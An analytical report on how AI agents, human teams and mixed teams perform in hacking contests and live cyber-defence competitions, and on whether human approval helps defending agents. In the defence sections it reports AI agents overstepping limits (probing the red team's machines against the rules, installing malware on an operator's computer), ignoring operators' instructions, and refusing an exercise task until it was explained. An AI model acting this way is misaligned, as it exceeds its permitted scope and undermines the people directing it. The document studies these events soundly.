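| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 4,600 | Third |
| Proprietary agent with Opus 4.1 | 10 | 4,300 | Fifth |

The published solve rates imply that the average human team solved about 4.3 challenges, so the best agent solved nearly three times as many. It needed roughly four hours of running time and $95 of model use. The score depended heavily on the model, and the same framework scored only 1,100 points with Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the three.

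The first row of the table comes from a later test. The agent's developers worked with it on the five challenges it had failed, giving occasional hints. Together they solved two more, so the human contribution was 800 points.

One of the two was a program with a graphical window that revealed the flag when the user typed the right password. The agent had no display, so the program wouldn't start, and it spent its whole budget trying to fix that. A person told it to read the program's code instead of running it, supplied a password list that a firewall had blocked, and suggested that it look at more of the code. The agent then worked out the flag.

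Some of the 800 points may not have come from human judgement. The developers knew which challenges the agent had failed, and nobody gave the agent another attempt without their help for comparison. A machine with a display and a copy of the password list would also have avoided two of the obstacles. However, the agent's second place slightly overstates how well a team could expect its agent to do in a live contest, because this agent was the best of 12 and the team would have to choose in advance.

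### Why players got less from the same models

Before the contest, 80% of the participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but their most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and pasted back the output within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of the suggested commands after reviewing them, so rejections of good commands can't explain much of what went wrong.

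Tang and colleagues' main finding about delegation is that teams handed the AI assistant larger tasks as the contest went on. Their more detailed analysis found this only among lower-scoring teams and less experienced AI users, who moved from specific questions to ones like "What should I try next?" Higher-scoring teams gave the assistant whole challenges early on, probably to collect the easy points, and later broke the harder ones into small tasks.

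The researchers concluded that the players often limited performance more than the models did. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks with a known outcome, compared with 27% for the less experienced. They more often guided the model through a problem in steps, and the best players also gave it information it had no access to, such as that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Novices left out such details. Some kept resubmitting the same challenge in one long conversation, hoping for a better answer.

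This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, and those who reported a high number are probably also good at security challenges. The 41 participants were volunteers. The human scoreboard also mixes players with and without the assistant, so it can't show how much the assistant helped.

The players also had a worse tool than the agents did. The best agents could type commands into a terminal, read the results and install whatever they needed, while players had to copy text between a chat window and their own computers. Anthropic noticed the same difference when it entered Claude in PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, in March 2025. Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher typed information into a chat by hand, and did much better once it could use a set of standard hacking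 tools directly.

A person relaying messages therefore slows down a capable model and may leave out something important, which is a good reason to let the model run its own tools. But the two extra solves suggest that the person's judgement still has some value.

### Hybrid teams at CSAW

The results of the 2025 CSAW student contest are similar. Xi and colleagues compared the number of challenges, out of 16, that each kind of team solved:

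| Kind of team | Teams | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop: people talk to a model and run the tools | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid: agents work and people step in | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

Hybrid teams did best, but the comparison with autonomous teams includes only three hybrid teams and two autonomous ones. Two of the hybrids solved nine challenges each, and the third solved five, no more than the weaker autonomous team. Randomly assigning the labels "hybrid" and "autonomous" to these five teams would give the hybrids at least as large a lead three times in ten.

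The teams also chose their own way of working, and those able to build an agent were probably more skilled to begin with. The comparison includes only the 22 of 38 teams that solved something with valid evidence, and nobody knows how many of the other 16 tried to use agents and failed.

The results by category suggest that people helped with reverse engineering, in which players work out what a compiled program does. Autonomous teams solved none of the three reverse-engineering challenges, while hybrid teams solved 44% of them on average. On web challenges, autonomous teams did better, solving 50% against the hybrid teams' 33%. Tang and colleagues' human teams also did slightly better than the average agent at reverse engineering, at about 20% against 17%, but their best agent solved two of the three challenges. Any human advantage in that category may therefore have been only over weak agents.

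### From 19 out of 20 to none

Live contests can show which challenges agents could solve by themselves and how quickly that changed, but most don't test the same agent with and without people.

In March 2025 the research organisation Palisade Research and the security training company Hack The Box ran a contest called AI vs. Humans. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report that four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The organisers had expected agents to solve about half. To make the contest easy to enter, they had used only cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that an agent could work on without connecting to another machine. The best human teams were as fast as the agents, which their members attributed to years of practice with standard techniques.

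Published accounts give different totals for this event. According to Petrov and Volkov, 403 teams registered, but only 158 solved at least one challenge. These were 152 human teams and six AI teams, one of which ran two agents. The best agent, CAI, came 20th, placing it in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of those that solved a challenge. Anthropic reports that Claude came 30th of 161 teams and fourth of eight AI teams. This is almost certainly the entry that Petrov and Volkov call FCT, which came from a leading AI company and also finished 30th with 19 solves. Petrov and Volkov list only two agents above FCT and seven in all, so Anthropic apparently counted another AI entry.

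A week later, two of the AI teams entered four agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger and more varied Hack The Box event. CAI again did best but solved only 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th of 8,129 registered teams, 3,994 of which solved at least one challenge. *CAI* (2025), a paper by the agent's developers, reports that it was 22nd after three hours, when they switched it off, which explains its low final rank. The other three agents, all from Palisade, each solved five challenges or fewer, partly because the researchers hadn't designed their software to connect to external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required.

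From these results, Petrov and Volkov estimated that an agent had a 50% chance of solving a challenge that took the top 1% of human teams about 78 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. The estimate is probably too low even for the models of that time, because the best agent ran for only three hours of a five-day contest.

Claude's other puzzle contests in 2025 covered a wide range of difficulty:

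| Contest | Date | Challenges solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| PlaidCTF | April | None | – |
| DEF CON qualifier | April | None | – |
| Airbnb's invitational | June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier are among the hardest puzzle contests. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, which was typical because about 70% of the teams there also solved nothing, but the best human teams were far ahead of Claude.

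Claude's rank in the Airbnb event depended on when it was measured. Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and stood fourth. It solved only two more in the next two days, while people kept working and 35 teams overtook it. Agents of that period seem to have either solved a challenge quickly or failed to solve it.

Live contests are a better guide to agents' ability than public collections of old challenges, whose solutions are often online. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that agents in the CTFusion experiments solved an average of 14.4% of the challenges in a public collection but only 6.3% in live contests. When the CTFusion researchers gave one agent web search, they found 63 cases in which it had copied a published flag.

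### NeuroGrid and the best team of 958

In November 2025 Hack The Box held NeuroGrid, where AI teams and human-only teams worked on the same 36 challenges over three days. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* gives the numbers of teams:

| | AI teams | Human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 156 | 1,337 |
| Attempted a challenge | 120 | 958 |
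| Solved a challenge | 87 | 441 |
| Most challenges solved by one team | 32 | 36 |

Hack The Box describes the AI teams as having human oversight, and they probably differed in how much they used it. The player 0ca, who wrote *Neurogrid CTF* (2025), finished fifth among them with an agent that captured 38 of 45 flags. He solved nothing himself, but he may have helped a little by watching for moments when the agent gave up and encouraging it to try something else.

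NeuroGrid therefore compares people who had agents with people who, as far as anyone knows, did not. AI teams did better on average at every level of difficulty, with the largest advantage on medium challenges. However, there were three challenges that no AI team solved, while a human team solved all 36.

The human team's perfect score shows that people could still solve problems that the agents of late 2025 could not. It is weaker evidence that the best human-only teams were better than the best teams in the other group. There were eight times as many human-only teams, so if the two groups had been equally good, the top team would have been human-only about 89% of the time.

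Hack The Box's report that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams also needs care, because the company calculated the ratio of solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the ratios. For example, if AI teams solved one challenge 40% of the time and another 3% of the time, while human teams solved them 20% and 0.5% of the time, the ratios would be 2 and 6. Their average is 4, but the AI teams would have solved only 2.1 times as many challenges per team. Among the top 5% of each group, which is only six of the 120 AI teams, the reported ratio falls to 1.69.

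### Full scores at BSidesSF

By early 2026, agents could solve nearly all the challenges in some contests. At BSidesSF, a long-running San Francisco event with easy to medium challenges, only one team came close to solving them all in 2025, but in 2026, 16 of 688 teams did.

The winner was Veria Labs, a company founded by members of the top-ranked American team of 2024 and 2025. Veria Labs' *CTF Agent* describes the company's software, which runs several AI models on each challenge at once and takes the first flag any of them finds. Another model coordinates them and passes useful discoveries between them. The company built the software in a weekend and used it to solve all 52 challenges.

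Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a first-hand account of the event, reports that the top ten teams had fully automated the work with software that watched for new challenges, started agents on each one and submitted the flags. The writer, who came fifth playing alone in 2025, estimated that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. This time the writer ran Claude Code on many challenges at once and occasionally steered it. The writer solved almost everything this way but missed the top ten because teams with equal scores were ranked by speed.

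At BSidesSF, agents solved every challenge except a few that required searching public information about people or places, so people could add few solves. Waiting for a person to read a result or submit a flag could drop a team several places in the rankings. In a contest like this, a team may do best if its people do all their work before the start.

Agents didn't reach this level in every contest. *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, by Orange and Wu, reports that a group of agents they developed ran unsupervised for 24 hours at BearcatCTF 2026 and solved 40 of 44 challenges. The agents finished 20th of 362 teams. Include Security judged in April that agents still couldn't solve most of the challenges at the hardest contests by themselves, although by December 2025 they could reportedly solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, one of those contests.

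### An AI entrant at Codegate

Codegate, an international contest in Seoul, invited an autonomous entrant to its final in July 2026. The Korean university KAIST had built this "AI hacker" with the contest's organisers, reports 김 (2026) in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*. It faced strong opponents, 20 teams from eight countries that had qualified from a field of 3,333 people, according to 박 (2026) in *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*.

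김 (2026), reporting from the hall in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, wrote that the AI entrant was seventh at one point on the first day. It finished 18th, near the bottom. Like Claude at the Airbnb event, it seems to have solved what it could early and then fallen behind.

The autonomous agent's opponents at Codegate also used AI, though some people took the result as a victory for human strategy and judgement over AI. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, attributes the winning result largely to a strategy of combining several AI models. Codegate was therefore mainly a contest between mixed teams and one autonomous agent. The mixed teams won comfortably, but they may have had better models or larger budgets. Finding out what their people added would have required running the winners' own agents alone.

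There is little public evidence on how teams used AI in the DEF CON final of August 2026. According to Include Security, players at the 2025 final solved two challenges with major help from language models, but the models were of little use on the rest. The 2026 qualifier, held in May, was a mostly conventional puzzle contest. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes a joint Brazilian team of about 73 people. A team of that size could gain a lot from working in parallel, and anyone can now get part of that advantage by running more agents.

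Results since September provide little evidence about the newest models. South Korea's science ministry awarded the prizes for its AI hacking contest on 2 December. 안 (2026) reports in *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최* that the 40 teams in the final had to design agents that solved security tasks by themselves. But the teams used four Korean-made models, and the published results don't compare the agents with people.

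### Why rankings mislead

Strong players have adopted AI faster than weak ones. At Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies' security teams, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an account for an AI agent, compared with 16 of the next 75, according to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, observes that the people who brought AI help were those who needed it least. The best teams would probably have finished high anyway, so these figures don't show that agents lift teams to the top.

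Those accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags. The share found by AI could be much higher, because a player who gets a flag from an agent and submits it personally counts as a human solver.

The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. Hack The Box warns that the number and mix of challenges changed over those years, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to AI.

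Ties also make rank a less reliable measure of hacking ability. In the AI vs. Humans contest, agents with the same number of solves finished 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd. The researcher responsible for Claude was moving house and started it 32 minutes late. Without that delay, which had nothing to do with Claude's hacking ability, it would have finished 22nd instead of 30th.

A team that spends more can work faster because it can run more agents at once. It is less clear how much the extra spending helps an agent solve hard challenges. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the proprietary agent cost about $420 with Opus 4.1, more than four times as much as with Sonnet 4.5, and scored 600 points lower. To allow a fair comparison, contests would need to publish each team's spending next to its score, which hardly any do.

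Some of the figures also come from companies with something to sell. Hack The Box, which sells training for people and for AI agents, concludes from its two contests that human oversight remains necessary. It may be right, but neither contest tested agents without oversight. The start-up Tenzai has the opposite interest. It announced that its agent beat 99% of 125,000 players in six contests at a cost of $5,000, according to OODA Loop's *This Startup's AI Beat 99% Of Humans In Six Elite Hacking Competitions*. Beating 99% of entrants is less impressive than it sounds, because large open contests attract many people who solve little or nothing. At Cyber Apocalypse, for example, more than half of the registered teams solved no challenges.

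### Banning language models

Some organisers have tried to keep AI out. LakeCTF, a contest run from the Swiss university EPFL, banned all generative AI, including code completion. Its *The no-LLM policy* argues that when some players solve challenges with a chatbot, beginners lose the motivation to learn and challenge authors lose the motivation to write. The organisers considered allowing only free models but decided against it because they wanted a simple rule and expected free models to improve.

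The organisers also admitted they would not enforce the ban. Players use their own computers and could run a model unnoticed, so the organisers decided to trust them, as they already did with the rule against sharing flags. According to EPFL, LakeCTF was the first major open contest with a complete ban, and the players reacted very positively.

Organisers can't always rely on trust. At RITSEC 2026, they asked teams to explain solutions that looked suspicious. In *ritsec 2026*, sylvie, one of the organisers, writes that people who had done the work themselves explained it readily and often had opinions about the challenge. But most of the teams they asked sent immaculately formatted text and scripts that looked machine-written. The organisers didn't disqualify anyone for a suspicious explanation alone, because it wasn't proof.

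Undeclared AI use makes it hard to measure what people can do alone. If one in five supposedly human-only teams uses an agent, the human average goes up, and AI appears to help less than it does. The distortion is greater at the top of the rankings, because a single such team can take first place. A writer for Include Security saw ChatGPT open on almost half of the players' screens at BSidesSF in 2025, so even that year's rankings aren't a clean human baseline.

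Shapira, an active player, expects contests to split into those for AI systems and those for people without AI. That would suit players, but if the events used different challenges, it would be harder to compare people with AI systems. Organisers could avoid this by giving agents the same challenges at the same time as a supervised human-only event, as Tang and colleagues did on their campus.

### Do mixed teams still beat autonomous agents?

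The answer depends on the difficulty of the challenges, and for each level it has changed within about a year:

| Challenges | What agents could do alone | What people seemed to add |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to medium | 19 of 20 in March 2025, nearly everything at BSidesSF in early 2026 | By 2026, almost no extra solves, and possibly delay |
| Mixed difficulty | 12 of 17 with models from late 2025, 40 of 44 at BearcatCTF in 2026 | Two extra solves in the one direct test |
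| Hardest | None in April 2025, still a minority a year later | Probably a good deal until at least mid-2026, but nobody measured it |

On easy and medium challenges, mixed teams no longer have an advantage over a well-built agent, although people still contribute by preparing the agent. On challenges of mixed difficulty, a few human hints still helped in late 2025. Those hints mostly got the agent out of dead ends, which better agents may now be able to escape without help.

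In the summer of 2026, the hardest contests were where people most plausibly still made a difference. Mixed teams won at Codegate, and the autonomous entrant finished far behind them, in 18th place. But that was one agent, and much stronger models have come out since, so its result is not a safe guide to what the best agents could do in December.

A team could settle the question for itself by running a second copy of its agent on the same challenges, with the same budget and no human help, and comparing the two scores. Tang and colleagues' best run cost $95, and at that price hundreds of teams could afford to do this at every major contest.

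## Defending a live network against attackers

Running a second copy of an agent is a simple test in a puzzle contest, where the challenges stay the same. The test is much harder when people are attacking the agent's network, because they change their methods as they go and never treat two teams exactly alike. The main contests of this kind are the US collegiate cyber defence competitions, in which students keep a business network running while professionals break into it. Anthropic began entering Claude in them in 2025.

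### Running a business under attack

The University of Texas at San Antonio held its first collegiate cyber defense competition in 2005 for five schools. By 2019, 241 schools were taking part, according to CIAS, the university centre that started the competition. The best regional teams go on to the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC). The competition's *Rules and Requirements* (2025) limits each team to eight students and forbids outside help. Volunteers play the company's customers and employees, and a "red team" of professional security testers plays the intruders.

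The students take over running a network that somebody else set up, and they may not attack anybody. They earn points for keeping services such as email and websites available, and for completing "injects", business tasks that management assigns throughout the event. They lose points for breaking service agreements, for needing the organisers to restore a system, and for successful break-ins, though an accurate report on a break-in can reduce the penalty.

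The weights vary by region. NECCDL, which covers the Northeast, gives half the points for services and half for business tasks, and the red team can take away up to half of the possible total. If 10,000 points are available, a team that earns 4,500 for services and 3,500 for business tasks, then loses 2,000 to the red team, finishes with 6,000. If it had disconnected every service at the start, the red team might have taken nothing, but the team would have scored at most 3,500, all from business tasks.

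Defending a live network tests defence more directly than a puzzle contest does. The defenders don't know what the intruders have found, and a repair that locks out customers is a failure. A member of the winning team explains in Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) that the attackers try to stay unnoticed, so the students have to look for unusual traffic. In UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026), the captain of the San Antonio students says one of their hardest periods came when the systems that check users' identities went down and the team had to rebuild them from scratch while new business requests kept arriving.

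### Claude's entries in 2025

In February 2025 Claude placed 10th of 28 in the eight-hour qualifier for the western regional. Anthropic cautions that the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the students, so the result is weak evidence of how well Claude could defend a network.

The entry also had problems unrelated to the red team. Anthropic's researchers had accidentally given Claude an outdated tool for running commands. Claude also could not hold eight hours of events in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, so it regularly summarized its progress and continued from the summary. This generally worked, but eventually Claude began producing what Anthropic calls "quasi-philosophical rumination" instead of defending the network.

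The regional in March lasted 16 hours over two days, and Claude came sixth of nine. It had better tools this time, and Anthropic gave separate agents specific jobs, such as securing machines or responding to break-ins. Anthropic reports that Claude's services withstood attacks that did more damage to the students' services. However, Claude didn't have to protect physical devices such as security cameras, because reproducing the students' exact set-up wasn't feasible.

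One server defeated Claude by showing an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, to anyone who logged in. The animation filled Claude's context window, and the summary that followed left out that Claude had been trying to log in. Keane Lucas, the Anthropic researcher who ran the entries, points out in Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* that a person could have stopped the animation with a keyboard shortcut. A few seconds of human help could have solved the problem, as could a better tool for displaying text.

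### The western regional in 2026

Anthropic again entered AI teams in 2026, two in the qualifier and one in the western regional on 27 and 28 March. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, by red team member Qweary (2026), is the fullest account. At the regional, two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, which came fifth of nine. It had the same network and business tasks as the eight student teams, apart from a few pieces of physical equipment.

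The AI team did worse than most student teams at keeping services running and limiting the points it lost to the red team. But Qweary believes the AI team answered more business tasks than all the student teams combined. Although the judges found more than half of those answers nonsensical, made up or incomplete, the rest probably account for much of the team's fifth-place finish.

Anthropic gave each of the eight student teams $100 of Claude use, so the team of agents was competing against people who could consult the same family of models. Qweary sees the students' better service record as evidence for the value of human judgement. That may be right, but nobody has published how much the students used Claude or how they would have done without it.

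The AI team made two mistakes that a human supervisor might have caught. It printed a boastful letter to the red team, which replied that some of the AI team's services and files could not be trusted. Soon afterwards, while recovering from an outage, the AI team began shutting down its own services to remove supposed intruders. Qweary attributes the shutdowns to the red team's reply, and the timing makes that plausible. The AI team eventually corrected itself but lost a lot of time.

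It also began probing the red team's computers. Under the national rules, a team that attacks systems outside its own network faces immediate disqualification, but Qweary mentions only that the organisers spoke to the AI team about the rules. The organisers' leniency may therefore have helped the AI team finish fifth.

### Seventh of eleven at the national final

Ten student teams and one AI team competed in the national final on 24 and 25 April 2026. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says that the AI team had up to 32 agents and little help from Anthropic's employees. The AI team finished seventh, just behind the San Antonio students. Its placing is probably unofficial, because the rules require competitors to be full-time students and exclude exhibition teams from the rankings.

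| Event | Claude's place | Teams below it | Main difference in conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | 18 | The red team attacked Claude less aggressively |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | 3 | Claude had no physical devices to defend |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | 4 | As in 2025, and the students had Claude credit |
| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | 4 | Each team faced its own group of attackers |

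The results are consistent with gradual progress, since the students at the final were stronger than those at the regionals. But the models, the number of agents, the networks and the attackers all changed between events, so the table can't show how much the agents improved.

All ten student teams had qualified for a national final. Six finished above the AI agents, and four finished below them, even though the agents worked almost entirely without people. The Star concludes that AI systems can't yet match the country's most promising computer science students, but the results support that only for the top six teams. Even that comparison may be out of date, because Anthropic has released much stronger models since April.

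### People directing the attacking agents

Many of the attackers at the final directed AI agents of their own. Dan Borges, a security engineer, gave his agents the repetitive job of installing malicious software on several dozen machines while he planned the next stage. He said they let him work faster and on more machines at once. But one agent also installed it on Borges' own computer, apparently to find out what the software could do.

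David Cowen and Evan Anderson, who attacked the AI team, used Claude Code to plan and carry out attacks. While Cowen was out buying lunch, one agent detected that a defending team had installed new software, broke in using the software's default password and shared the password with the other agents. Cowen still said the agents were only as good as the people using them. He and Anderson limited them to particular tasks and tried to catch serious mistakes.

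Qweary also attacked at the final, using Swarnam, a group of Claude agents that Qweary had built for the purpose. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026) describes how Qweary interrupted the agents after noticing that they had ignored repeated instructions to cover their tracks. While checking what they had left behind, Qweary found login details that a defender had left there, and the attackers used them for the rest of the event. The agents also often refused to attack a simulated water treatment plant unless a person explained that it was part of an exercise.

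According to these accounts, people chose the targets, set the limits and stopped the agents when they made mistakes. This work was plausibly useful, but the accounts come from the people who did it, and nobody had the same agents attack the same team without human direction.

There is somewhat more evidence about what the agents added to the people. At the western regional, four student volunteers on the red team used Swarnam and four did not, and Qweary calls the difference immense. Qweary personally reported more than 30 successful attacks on the first day, up from 5 to 10 over a whole event before building Swarnam. But the 2026 network was also the largest the organisers had built for the regional, which gave attackers more targets, and Qweary had gained experience during the year. The gain was probably real, but it shows only that people did better with agents than without them.

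### How much the attackers affected the ranking

About 30 attackers took part in the final, and the organisers assigned two to four of them to each team. Each team, including the AI team, therefore faced different attackers, which makes every team's ranking uncertain.

Qweary's figures suggest that the effect could be large. The student team that Qweary's group attacked earned less than 1,000 points from its services, while the group's accepted attack reports were worth more than 2,500. If another group had achieved 20% less, the difference would have been at least 500 points, more than half of what the students earned. The accounts don't give the gaps between teams, so it isn't clear how many places a team would have moved with 500 more or fewer points.

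It is also unclear whether the AI team was lucky or unlucky in its opponents. Cowen and Anderson were experienced, but they relied heavily on AI and sometimes left it unattended. Seventh place is reasonable evidence that a team of agents could compete with good student teams, but poor evidence that the agents were worse than the sixth-place team or better than the eighth.

In one part of the final, the red team hid the same malicious software on every team's network and activated it later. According to Qweary, only the San Antonio students found it in time, and services went down for nearly everybody else. If that includes the AI team, it did no worse on this attack than nine of the ten student teams. One attack isn't enough to rank the teams, but it is a fairer comparison than the final table because they all faced the same threat.

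### Agents against agents

If the attackers are programs, researchers can run many matches under nearly equal conditions. Several groups have done this since 2025 with agents that attack and defend at the same time, but no published match included a person, either to play or to approve the agents' actions.

The early trials were small. In October 2025 *Cybersecurity AI*, the source of the 15-minute matches described earlier, used 23 attack-defence contests in which each side had one agent for attack and one for defence, all running Claude Sonnet 4. In the 20-minute matches of *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, alias1, a model from the benchmark's own developers, played GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines. Against GPT-5 it won on two machines, lost on four and tied on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4 it won on three, lost on two and tied on five. These results are too close, on only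 ten machines, to show which model was better.

In a January 2026 paper with the same main title, *Cybersecurity AI*, researchers gave some agents extra guidance based on a map of possible attack routes. Teams with guidance for the attacker, the defender or both played a team with none, and every agent used the same model. The researchers concluded that guiding only the attacker could not make up for an unguided defence.

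CyberArena, a study by researchers from the organisation 2077AI, several University of California campuses and other institutions, is much larger. Its 466 matches featured 12 entrants, each a model paired with an agent framework. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes the design in 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026):

1. Two agents each ran a copy of the same vulnerable service and could reach the other's copy. The 40 challenges came from past attack-defence contests and from real flaws in open-source software.
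2. A match had three rounds of 20 minutes, and a team's patches stayed in place from one round to the next.
3. Automatic checks tested whether each service still did its job.
4. A third of the score came from capturing the opponent's flags, a third from protecting one's own and a third from keeping the service working.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.8. The other ten entrants scored between 56.3 and 68.5. The order of the top two is uncertain because Opus 5 won three of their eight direct matches, lost two, and drew three.

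The study also shows how much an active defender matters. Three of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3, all solved the same 30 of the 40 challenges within two attempts when nobody was defending. In the third round of live matches, they captured the flag on those 30 challenges only 52%, 37% and 35% of the time, respectively. The opponents' patches probably explain much of the drop, but the attackers also had to spend part of each round defending their own service.

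Speed was one of the clearest advantages of GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest-scoring entrant. It installed its first patch after a median of 2.3 minutes, compared with 3.9 to 12.3 minutes for the others. In one match it captured Claude Opus 4.8's flag after 42 seconds and patched its own service 30 seconds later. Opus 4.8 made a more thorough repair, fixing the same flaw and two variants of it in a single patch, but installed it only after 18.9 minutes.

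These results don't mean that defenders have the advantage in general. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) compared how well agents attacked and repaired vulnerable software. They were better at attacking in some cases and at repairing in others, depending on the environment, the agent and the type of flaw.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of this evidence shows whether human approval helps or harms a defending agent. The student competitions have people and agents on separate teams, and the matches between agents have no people. To find out, researchers would have to run the same defending system against the same attacker, with and without human approval.

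The closest study is *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), in which either a person or a program defended a simulated cloud network of six connected points for 40 rounds. Both faced the same kind of attacker, a program that learned from experience which moves worked. This avoids the main weakness of the student competitions. But the network was highly simplified, and the person replaced the automated defender instead of supervising it. In separate, fully automated runs, the type of attacker affected the outcome more than the type of defender did, which is another reason to keep the attacker the same.

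Requiring approval would probably help some decisions and harm others. At the 2026 western regional, more than half of the AI team's answers to business tasks were unacceptable. If 50 of 100 answers were bad, the reviewer from the earlier override example would stop 30 of the bad ones and reject two or three good ones. Stopping a bad answer earns little by itself, but the agents may have time to write a better one before the deadline.

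Patches leave much less time for human approval. If a person took five minutes to approve GPT-5.6 Sol's first patch, its median time to first patch would rise from 2.3 minutes to 7.3, and it would no longer be faster than many of the other entrants. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes tests of an autonomous defender in which the attacking program, in some scenarios, paused for only 15 or 30 seconds between steps, too little time for a person to approve a response. Human attackers can also be fast. Qweary's group controlled a central part of its target's network within 15 minutes of the start of the national final.

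A useful experiment would therefore run the same agents in at least four ways:

| Version | What happens before an action takes effect |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Nothing |
| Full approval | A person approves or rejects every change |
| Selective approval | A person reviews only risky actions, such as shutting down a service |
| Delay only | Software waits as long as a person would, then approves everything |

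The difference in results between the first two versions is the human contribution as defined earlier. The last version, which adds only the delay, separates the benefit of the person's judgement from the harm of waiting for it. If full approval beat the delay-only version but lost to the autonomous one, people would be making good decisions too slowly. The researchers should also vary the attacker's speed, because almost any human approval would look harmful if the attacker paused briefly enough between steps.

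Tests with active defenders are harder to build than tests without them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) consider such tests necessary but warn that they are more expensive and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) agree that practice networks that don't respond to an attack have become too easy for current agents.

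A first version need not cost much, though. GPT-5.6 Sol cost an average of $17.70 per one-hour match in CyberArena, so running the defending side for 100 matches with full approval and 100 without would cost about $3,500. It would also require at least 100 hours of a skilled reviewer's time. These 200 matches would be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

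## Does the lesson of chess carry over to cyber defence?

Since nobody has run the same defending agents with and without human approval, predictions about which defenders will cope rely partly on analogy. Chess is an obvious choice, and it supports a pessimistic argument with four premises:

1. In chess, the human contribution fell to zero or below as engines improved.
2. Cyber attack and defence share the features that caused the fall.
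3. Some attackers will run machines without human approval.
4. Against those attackers, a defender who keeps people in the decisions will be too slow or too weak.

If all four are true, defenders who keep people in their decisions will not stay competitive.

Defenders such as hospitals don't compete against each other, so "competitive" must mean something slightly different here than in a tournament. A sensible reading is that a defender stops being competitive when human approval leads to clearly more damage than the same machines would have allowed without it. The conclusion is then that human involvement will make defence worse by enough to matter.

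People still draw opposite lessons from chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi think humans can still help by selecting and supervising the machines, while according to an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, humans contribute nothing. Neither source is about defending networks, so applying either lesson to cyber defence requires further argument.

Premise 1 is probably true of choosing moves during a game, but it is less certain than people often assume, because no tournament compared the best centaurs with their own engines. It also leaves open whether people still help by preparing an engine. The other three premises need more attention.

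### Premise 2: does hacking resemble chess?

Chess engines improved for decades because their developers could run enormous numbers of games and see which version won. An engine is also given the whole position, so its human partner rarely has relevant information that the engine lacks. Both conditions helped make the engine's remaining errors rare and hard for a person to recognise.

Chess has fixed rules, limited options and no hidden information. A LessWrong reader raised this objection to Gwern Branwen's view of centaurs (human-machine teams), and it also applies to applying the lesson of chess to cyber defence. Branwen replied, under the post by avturchin, that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from such games when they liked the result.

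Branwen's reply works against anyone who cited freestyle chess as proof that human-machine teams would last, then called chess irrelevant once engines no longer needed human help. But someone who never relied on that hopeful lesson can consistently reject the discouraging one too.

The objection is too broad, because hidden information alone doesn't guarantee people a role. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, where players can't see each other's cards. A person has an advantage only if they know something the machine doesn't and have time to use it. In security, whether they do seems to depend on which side they are on.

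*One does not simply defend agentically*, a post by Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), opens with a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker gets a clear signal of success, such as an exploit that works, and a failed attack may do the attacker no harm. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, writes that defenders often get no such signal and that they act on the systems they are trying to protect. A bad firewall rule can therefore stop a business as effectively as an intruder can.

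| Feature | Chess | Cyber attack | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is success easy to recognise? | Yes, from the result | Usually | Often not |
| Does the machine have all the relevant information? | Yes | No | No, and staff may know things that nobody has written down |
| Can the machine practise cheaply? | Yes | Yes, on copies of software | Partly, on simulated networks |
| What does a mistake cost? | At most a game | Often little, unless it reveals the attacker | Possibly an outage |

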